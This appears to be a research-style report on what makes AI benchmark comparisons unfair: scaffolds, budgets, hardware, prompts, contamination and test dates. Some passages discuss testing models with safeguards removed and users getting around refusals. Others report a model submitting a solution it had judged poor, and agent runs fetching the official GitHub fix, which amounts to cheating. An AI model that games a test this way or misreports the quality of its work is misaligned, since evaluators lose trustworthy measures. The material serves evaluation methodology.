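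A pricing error can easily make budgets unequal. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so Epoch's software charged the model's tokens at the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real price was about twice as high, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. Epoch later recalculated the costs and dropped one solution, a disproof of conjecture 1 that had cost $405, but it could not undo the error's effect on how Astra worked. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it might have paced its work differently with the correct figure. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted this flaw rather than discard the run. They disclosed it in a footnote, because the score alone would not have shown that Astra had worked under a different limit.

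The fixed budget must also cover translating the model's argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about what the four other models could prove without Lean.

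The scaffold gave models helper agents, a memory and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but these may have made no difference to the score. In OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, neither the richer scaffold nor the library raised accuracy above that of a basic agent with few tools. Differences in access are a reason to check for an effect on scores, but they don't always have one.

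Announcements of AI discoveries seldom come with accounts like these. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", so readers learn how many problems were solved but not how many were tried. Reported costs can be incomplete too. When OpenAI's then-unreleased model solved ten open problems in August, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the result was fantastic for $2,000, but that a full price would include failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model.

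Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This total can't be used as any model's score because it mixes solvers, budgets and methods. It does show that solvers with more resources could exceed the benchmark's 3%.

### Memory and processing power

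On tasks where a model installs software and runs programs, the computer it works on affects the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks with a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

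The 6-point difference has two causes. Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a task's container, the isolated environment where the model works, if memory use exceeded the recommended amount even for a moment. These shutdowns and other infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

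The pattern changed above three times the recommended amount of memory. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model use more demanding methods, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the usual data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, even when it is the same for both.

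The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repairs need less memory. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each, and five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for the other Anthropic models tested, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models, so the 6 points can't be used to correct a rival's score.

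Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on such benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. A useful report gives the amount of memory guaranteed to each task, the amount at which the system kills the task, the time limit and the number of crashes. Outside testers are at some disadvantage because they have to share the public service with other customers, while a developer can reserve hardware for its tests. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, although it has not measured this properly.

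### Versions that other people cannot use

Epoch's first Astra scores came from a version that the public could not yet use. Readers can't repeat such an early test, and the developer may still change the model before release, so a careful tester reruns at least part of the test once the model is out. The August results on ten open problems were even harder to compare, because OpenAI ran the unreleased model itself. An academic who tried the same problems that week with the best public model and failed would have learned little about OpenAI's methods, and nothing about whether the public model needed more attempts or better prompts.

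Some evaluators also get versions with fewer safeguards, like METR's "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest reason for such versions. It outlines how a developer might argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and defines an inability claim as a claim that the system can't do something "even absent any safeguards". A test in which the model refuses to write an attack doesn't support such a claim, since a user might find a way around the refusal.

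Suppose the public version of a model gets 100 hacking tasks, completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 30%. Leaving them out gives 60%, but this may overstate or understate the model's ability, because the refused tasks are probably not a random sample. Only a run without safeguards would show how many of the 50 the model could have done. The 30% is still the right figure for a security firm that wants to know how much work the public version will do for it.

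The term "without safeguards" also needs detail, because a developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers but leave in place the refusals the model learned in training. Two testers could both report a run without safeguards and have used quite different versions. The inventory should list which filters were off, whether the developer trained the model to refuse less, and how many times the model still refused.

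### Sight of the test problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. Access to the problems doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. But if OpenAI's models did much better on the 28 than on the 20, and other companies' models did not, that would suggest an unfair advantage. With so few problems, only a very large difference would be good evidence.

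Dates serve a similar purpose for public tests. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Many models did better on the 2024 edition than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10% to 20%, probably because the older problems were in their training data. Solutions to FrontierMath Erdős will also enter training data as they spread. Epoch's remedy is to remove every conjecture solved before a new model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. As of 29 October, no model it had tested had a published cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the solutions existed.

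### How far academic tests lag behind

Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median academic paper tests a model 10.45 points behind the best public one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a result that depends on how they built their audit. They searched a large index of research for papers on language models and kept 18,574 that tested a named model in medicine, law, coding, education, science or another applied field. An AI model extracted the details from the titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers where it was available. For each paper, they subtracted the Epoch score of the best model it tested from that of the best model publicly available on the test date.

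They could do this for about two thirds of the papers. The median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model of its day. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, a gap of four points between first and third. In 17.2% of papers the gap was zero because they tested the best model available.

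The size of the gap depends heavily on the test dates, and only 18.4% of the full texts give one. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. For example, they would date the test in a paper published on 1 July 2025 to 2 January 2025. If the test had actually taken place in the summer of 2024, they would be comparing the model with others that did not exist at the time, and their estimate of the gap would be too large.

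The median gap falls from 14.84 points with no assumed delay between test and publication to 3.83 with an assumed delay of 365 days. It stays positive throughout, so the existence of a lag is much better established than its size. Papers that state a test date don't require this assumption, and their median gap is 3.52 points. That figure is more reliable for those papers but may not hold for the rest, since 28% of medical papers give a test date and only 5% of coding papers do. Vague model names cause a smaller error. The audit normally counts a plain "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and taking the date into account lowers the main figure from 10.45 to 9.01.

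Settings are even harder to recover than dates. Of 524 full texts on reasoning models, 111 (21.2%) disclose whether reasoning mode was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. Readers of the remaining papers can't tell whether a poor result came from the model itself or from reasoning mode being off.

The audit compares the models academics tested with the best model available publicly or commercially, which they could use without special permission. It therefore does not show that academics test old models because they can't get new ones. Cost may well have stopped some of them from using the best model. Others may have wanted to match an earlier study, or worked under privacy rules that kept patient data on a hospital's own computers, but the audit has no record of their budgets or reasons. Slow publication can also make the gap look larger where the date is a guess. The gap grew by about 4 points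 a year, which could happen without any change in access if the best models improved faster than researchers changed their habits.

To distinguish between these explanations, a funder could give a randomly chosen half of a group of research teams free access to the newest models and see whether they test newer models than the other half. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders pay for access to models, but they do not estimate how much this would narrow the gap.

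## Measuring how much the scaffold adds

If an inventory shows that two sides used different scaffolds, the tester needs a rough estimate of how much that could change the scores. Experiments that change only the scaffold have found differences from under 1 point to 48 points. Differences tend to be large when one scaffold suits the task badly or when a run hits a limit such as the context window.

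### Where a scaffold acts during a coding task

In one hypothetical task, an online shop sometimes charges customers twice if they press "Pay" again after a slow response. The model has to find and fix the bug in a code base of 3,000 files, and the grader then runs tests the model has not seen.

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and recorded the simplest and most elaborate version of each part. The simplest version is usually the one in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, the command line.

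The tool interface affects the work from the first step, when the model looks for the payment code. In mini-SWE-agent, the model searches and edits files by writing commands, and it reads the raw search output. Claude Code has 43 separate tools, including ones for searching and editing. Small limits on tools matter too. By default, mini-SWE-agent kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, so if the shop's tests take two minutes, the model has to run them in the background and check the result later.

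After 60 steps the conversation holds dozens of files, most of them irrelevant. mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, and the run ends if the history outgrows the model's context. Claude Code and another coding scaffold, OpenCode, automatically condense the history into a summary. If the summary leaves out that two different functions send the charge, the model may fix only one of them.

Memory protects against that kind of loss because the model can write the names of both functions to a file and reread it after compaction. Codex CLI can also carry notes from one session to the next. This helps a developer returning to the same project, but it should help little on a benchmark where every task starts afresh.

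Some scaffolds prompt the model to keep a to-do list, or require it to write a plan before it can use tools. If the list includes "repair both functions", the model is less likely to stop after repairing one. Plans can also make the result worse. METR describes a run in Claude Code in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at step four, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

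A scaffold can make the model check its work by requiring it to run tests before it finishes, or by using a second call to review the repair. Here a good test would press "Pay" twice and count the charges. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues found that runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. Part of this difference may exist because runs that are going well are more likely to reach the testing stage.

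A scaffold can also choose among several attempts, either at the whole task or at each step. METR's Triframe scaffold chooses at each step. One call to the model advises on strategy, several others each propose an action, and further calls rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one. In the shop, Triframe might choose between disabling the button after one press and giving every payment a unique number.

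Finally, the scaffold may call other models, or more copies of the same one. Claude Code's main loop can start a subagent that reads the forty files of payment code and returns half a page of findings, which keeps the files themselves out of the main context.

There is little evidence on how much each part of a scaffold contributes. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who used an automated process to improve a scaffold that started with only a command line, until it reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. When they tested the components separately, they found that the gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code that intervenes between calls, and not from the system prompt alone.

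### A 28-point gap on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions before running five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. ReAct, the plainest scaffold, lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater uses separate model calls to plan, act and rate. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

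The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault affected many of the Anthropic models' runs, so the result depends on how one treats the spoiled attempts.

| Model | Level 1, spoiled attempts left out | Level 2, spoiled attempts left out | Level 2, spoiled attempts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
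| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline figure of 28 points comes from Opus on the harder Level 2 questions, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. These scores exclude attempts in which Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages returned an error code that the client software could not read, a fault that mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. The figure is probably too high, because the questions on which a page failed to load may well have been harder than average. Counting all the excluded attempts as failures gives 14 points, which is probably too low.

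The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool used by the other two, and it had no text editor. These differences may account for much of the gap for Opus, because Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools and gave it almost the same advantage over ReAct in Starace's statistical model. Haiku's results are better evidence that the loop itself matters. On Level 1, Haiku scored only 22.6% in planner-then-executor, clearly below its score in Planner-Actor-Rater with the same tools.

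To save money, Starace ran every model with reasoning mode off, contrary to his original plan. A separate planning stage may help more when a model can't reason at length before it acts, and people who use these models for hard questions would normally leave reasoning on.

### What the leaderboards show

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run at Princeton, publishes accuracy and cost, and tests many models in more than one scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its results for 18 models to ask whether the model or the scaffold better explains the accuracy achieved at a given cost.

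They first converted scores to log-odds, so that a gain from 94% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. They then predicted each score from only the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold made for the benchmark reached the same accuracy as the leaderboard's general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate that to about two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold a year.

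The effect of switching scaffolds varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA the same switch helped some models and harmed others. Model rankings stayed much the same between scaffolds on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but changed substantially on most other benchmarks.

The finding that scaffolds explain more than models has several limitations. Most of the specialised scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the data are far from a crossed design. Nearly all the comparisons are with one particular general-purpose scaffold, and the scaffold would have explained less if that baseline had been better. The calculation also holds cost constant. Because strong models tend to be expensive, it may have attributed some of their advantage to cost instead of to the model. Gundlach and colleagues call the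 work a first pass and say the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They also disclose that Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance.

Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, collected 64 pairs of public results, most of them from the same leaderboard, in which one model ran in two scaffolds. The median difference was 15.6 points. The largest was 48, for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 6% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in the general-purpose scaffold and 54% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for repairing software. These figures overstate the effect of a typical change of scaffold, because for the pairs from SWE-bench's own records Donahue compared each model's lowest and highest results. He also writes with investors in mind and argues that scaffold companies are underfunded.

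### Experiments that found small differences

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
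| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues compared three models of nearly equal ability and found far more variance across scaffolds than across models. By their measure, the scores in the table show the opposite, varying about 4.5 times as much across models as across scaffolds, largely because Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models.

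Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences between scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of about 22 percentage points. GLM-5.3's scores still differed by only one task between scaffolds, and Kimi K3's by four.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus completed 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 completed 38% in Goose and 46% in both of the others. Each task was worth 2 percentage points, and only the 8-point difference could be distinguished from chance. All three scaffolds had nearly the same system prompt and the same written playbook, which removed one way they normally differ.

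The same experiment is better known for finding that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio looks doubtful. Goose's figure for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn, which is implausibly low for software that resends the conversation to the model at every turn. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out text that the other two scaffolds count. Vats and Golev consider the ratio reliable because it compares totals. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, which differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

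In February 2026 METR tested whether its simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were limiting models' performance. It compared the time horizons (the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time) of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

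METR suggests that the commercial scaffolds gained nothing because their makers designed them for work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR also notes that its adaptation of the two products was still rough, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5.

None of these experiments shows whether changing the scaffold affects the results more than rerunning the old one. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 tasks that take a person more than an hour, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run with the same scaffold. Each scaffold scored highest with some models,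 and the scaffolds' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, which was enough to show that in eight of twelve comparisons the true difference between scaffolds was probably no more than 5 points in either direction. They found two large effects, both involving OpenCode. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard ones.

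Their cost figures are more useful to a buyer than raw token counts because they apply the vendor's prices, including its separate price for cached text. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

### Why the results disagree

How much a scaffold appears to add depends heavily on the quality of the scaffold it is compared with. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the leaderboard figures that Donahue collected show Opus 4.5 at 42.2% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 77.8% in Claude Code. METR tested the same model on different tasks and found no advantage for Claude Code. It also used different scaffolds for comparison. METR had preliminary evidence that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it compared each commercial product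 with whichever of these two scaffolds was stronger for that model.

Limits on context and output length matter at least as much. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two ways of managing context in one scaffold. With a context of 20,480 tokens, the better method raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide context, the two methods gave similar results on the same benchmark. Output limits can have a comparable effect. Liu and Han found that OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B coincided with answers being cut off at the maximum length. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue these answers.

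Longer tasks don't seem to make the scaffold matter more just because they are long. METR's tasks include long ones, and Liu and Han found that no scaffold was consistently best on repairs that take a person hours. How a scaffold handles a long task probably doesn't matter much until the task fills the context or exhausts the budget. Models with a context of a million tokens, like those in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, will reach that point less often.

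A scaffold can also score badly because the tester didn't connect it properly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. METR had to correct some of its results because the scoring program had rejected right answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. Internet access can also distort scores. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs fetched the official fix from GitHub. A scaffold with a good web tool would have looked better at programming than it was.

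Many of the reported differences are also too small to detect reliably with the number of tasks used. Ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, according to work by Bjarnason and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. An experiment with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. *Harness or Model?* (2026) used 80 private tasks that no model could have seen and found no clear winner in two comparisons. But its margins of uncertainty were about 11 and 17 points wide, so it could have missed a difference of several points.

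A reasonable first guess is that two competent scaffolds will differ by 0 to 5 points on coding tasks when the model is capable and the context is generous. This estimate does not cover scaffolds designed for other work, tight budgets or small models.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Starace registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less as models improve, but had to reject it. Many people expect the same, because a stronger model can plan and check its work unprompted. On the easier questions, the gap shrank for stronger Anthropic models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, it showed no steady decline, at 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

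This is good evidence against a general rule, but it is not good evidence for the opposite rule. The figures for the harder questions are affected by the spoiled attempts and unequal tools described above, and the gap for GPT-5.5, also a leading model, was only 6 points. Donahue also found no decline. In his pairs, the gap grew by 0.24 points for each point on an index of model ability, which is nearly flat. However, his data end with models from October 2025 and mix benchmarks on which the rival scaffolds were very unequal.

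Minimal scaffolds are the best argument for the expected decline in how much scaffolds add. The reported scores for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although Barbaste and colleagues warn that these scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. With Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Liu and Han tested, mini-SWE-agent was 2 points behind Claude Code on the easier tasks and level with it on the hard ones. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, in which token use nearly doubled but a fixed model's score did not rise significantly.

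Weak models can gain a lot from a scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, using 5% of the questions from four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started with a higher score, gained less. Most of the improvement came from ordinary program code that took over parts of the reasoning, from sending each type of question to its own procedure, and from strict control of the answer format. In one of the four tests, the strong models found rules that determined the answers. Such a scaffold supplies much of the ability itself, so a model that already has the ability should gain less.

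Measuring in percentage points also exaggerates how much the benefit of a scaffold declines as models get stronger. When Dan and colleagues moved Inkling from Pi to OpenCode, its failures fell from 15.9% of tasks to 8.4%, a reduction of 47%. The same change reduced Kimi K3's failures from 4.0% to 2.3%, or by 43%. The improvement in points was more than four times as large for Inkling, the weaker model, but the share of failures removed was almost the same for both. GLM-5.3 gained nothing from the change, so the proportional benefit isn't constant across models either. Still, a shrinking gap between scaffolds on a nearly solved benchmark is poor evidence that stronger models no longer need them.

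Scaffolding that compensates for a model's weakness, such as forgetting to run the tests, probably helps less once newer models no longer have that weakness. Scaffolding that helps with outside constraints, such as letting GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between turns on ARC-AGI-3, should stay useful for longer.

### Models trained in their maker's scaffold

A developer can train a model inside the scaffold it sells. The model attempts thousands of tasks there, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The model may learn the format the edit tool requires, when the scaffold compacts the history, and which jobs to give to a subagent. The developer can also alter the scaffold to suit the model. Other companies can adapt their scaffolds to a finished model, but they can rarely retrain the model to fit.

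Gundlach and colleagues suggest that joint training may be why Claude models do so well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but they say they are speculating. In Donahue's figures, Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent grew from 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 24 for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for Opus 4.5. Joint training would produce that pattern, but so would a better scaffold that newer models can exploit more fully. With only 45 tasks, the size of each increase is uncertain.

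There is firmer evidence that training can make a model dependent on a scaffold. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on recorded runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the same models before fine-tuning varied far less. Leading commercial models seem much less dependent. Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds on Liu and Han's easier tasks, and no higher on the hard ones. METR found no advantage for Opus 4.5 in its developer's own scaffold. Developers presumably train their models on many kinds of tools, since they also sell the models to companies with their own scaffolds.

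Joint training makes it harder to choose the scaffold for a fixed-scaffold comparison. If every model runs in Claude Code, the Claude models may have an advantage, and other companies' models may need a compatibility layer to run there, as they did in Liu and Han's tests. A plain third-party scaffold avoids that advantage but may lack something a model learned to rely on. If two models rank in the same order in a plain scaffold and in their makers' own scaffolds, the choice matters less.

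### When a model can absorb its scaffold

If a scaffold helps by planning and searching, a developer might train the model on records of that process until it no longer needs the scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), Gai, Block and Risteski examine when this can work. They call the model with its scaffold the teacher, and a model trained on the teacher's recorded runs the student. The student must then do the same tasks without the scaffold.

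Their first experiments used tiny models, with about 680,000 parameters, on two tasks: completing strings of nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The scaffold let the model back out of bad moves or search through several lines of play. A student of the same size as the teacher's model never caught up, whatever the amount or mixture of training data. Three changes narrowed or closed the gap:

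- Larger students matched the teacher and eventually overtook it.
- A simpler scaffold, which merely deleted the last few tokens after an error and tried again, was one that a student of the same size could match on familiar kinds of problem.
- On a separate arithmetic task with 20 operations, a model trained to write out 19 of the steps did as well alone as with the scaffold, while models trained on much shorter chains fell far behind.

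Gai and colleagues then prove that in one setting a student can't catch up however it is trained. The task is to decide whether a network of N points contains a route from s to t along one-way links. In the scaffolded version, the model only answers whether one point links directly to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far, queries the model to find new points they link to, and continues until it reaches t or finds nothing new. This takes at most N² queries and an amount of memory proportional to N.

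The student has to answer the whole question itself. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. A chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length doesn't take the student outside TC⁰, because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all in parallel. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in a class called NL. Most experts believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such student can give the correct answer for every network.

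The proof has limited bearing on today's best models, because it covers only short chains of thought and they can write very long ones. It is also about getting every possible network right, and a model might do well on the networks that come up in practice. The proof is still useful because it shows that a model able to perform every step of a search may be unable to perform the whole search on its own, so failed attempts to train a scaffold's help into a model aren't always due to poor training.

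An experiment by Gai and colleagues on competition mathematics fits this account. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in a scaffold that generates many solutions and repeatedly merges them into new ones. With 85 calls per problem, the scaffold reached 43.6% accuracy. A student model of the same size, answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%, but a student with 4 billion parameters matched the scaffold. The student fell further behind as the scaffold made more calls.

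A larger model, or one that reasons for longer, should therefore be able to do some of the planning and searching that a scaffold once did for it, but it still needs the scaffold to connect it to other software. In the double-charging task, a strong model might not need the to-do list or the reviewer, but it would need a tool to run the shop's tests.

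## Measuring how much prompting and user skill add

Two people can use the same model in the same app and get answers of very different quality. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit. She can ask for a yes or no, or for an explanation. A tester can write down this choice of wording and format and repeat it exactly. The tenant can also paste in the contract, ask which rules apply, and then have the model check its answer against them. A strategy like this develops during the conversation and depends partly on the model's replies. A housing lawyer would also bring subject knowledge, so he would know that a missing inventory matters and would notice if the model relied on an outdated law.

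Wording and format affect what task the model attempts and how the grader reads its answer. Strategy affects how much information reaches the model and how many of its mistakes remain at the end. Subject knowledge affects what the user thinks to mention and which answers she accepts. Most benchmarks fix the wording and have no user, so their scores don't measure the effects of strategy or subject knowledge.

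### Wording and format

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in two versions, with and without answer options. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026, so they are recent but no longer the newest.

| Test | What a high score means | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change in points |
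|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't simply agree with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | It avoids answers based on stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | It knows facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | It knows academic subjects | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

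The three safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher without answer options, while the score on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, was lower. Options can help a model that doesn't know the answer, because it can eliminate the wrong ones. On the sycophancy questions, they may lower the score by showing the model the answer that would please the user. Gringras suggests this explanation but did not test it. Part of the drop on MMLU comes from questions that make little sense without their options. In the runs without a scaffold, leaving out three such questions reduced the drop from 8.8 points to 6.0.

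The two versions were also graded differently. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another AI model judged the open answers, so the changes combine the effects of format and grader. Elsewhere in the paper, replacing the AI judge with a search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. Gringras registered the paper's main study, on scaffolds, before collecting the data. He also fixed the design of the format experiment in advance, but labels its results exploratory.

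Format can also change which model scores higher. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 with multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) and 15 points lower with open answers (60.0% to 75.0%). Each of these scores comes from 140 answers to 70 questions. Gringras discloses that he built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6 and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by another model.

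A scaffold can change a question's format without the tester noticing. One of Gringras's scaffolds split each question into parts and usually dropped the answer options, which contributed to a 7.3-point fall in the average safety score. When he restored the options on 200 questions, four of the five models he tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses.

Popular prompting phrases help recent models less than their reputation suggests. In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* showed that models often did much better on reasoning problems when the prompt included examples worked out step by step. Even then, the gains did not transfer perfectly between models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) noted that step-by-step prompts had lowered scores on some tests, and that no phrase improved every model. Gringras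 asked five models from early 2026 to reason before answering 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained 5.5 points, Opus 4.6 gained 2.5 (only about five answers), and the other three changed by between −0.4 and +1.2.

Telling the model that it is an expert does not reliably help either. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton business school, found that prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not consistently improve accuracy, and that an expert persona from the wrong field sometimes reduced it. Asking the model to answer as a layperson or a small child often lowered the score. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the experiment covered six models and graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and its results contradict advice from several chatbot makers. A persona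 may still help set the tone of an answer, which the accuracy scores do not measure.

Instructions that change what the model looks for can have much larger effects. In another experiment, Gringras varied how forcefully a review step told the model to look for bias, using 300 BBQ questions and six models. The strongest wording reduced accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6, 13 for GPT-5.2 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Models tended to answer that the passage did not settle the question even when it did. Adding the same instruction, such as "check carefully for bias", to every prompt therefore affects some models more than others.

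Wording can also reveal who is asking. Gringras cites the study IatroBench, in which all five models tested gave less information when a clinical case was phrased as a patient's question than as a physician's consultation. If testers write medical questions in a doctor's language, the score may overstate what patients can get from the same model.

### Adapting prompts to a better model

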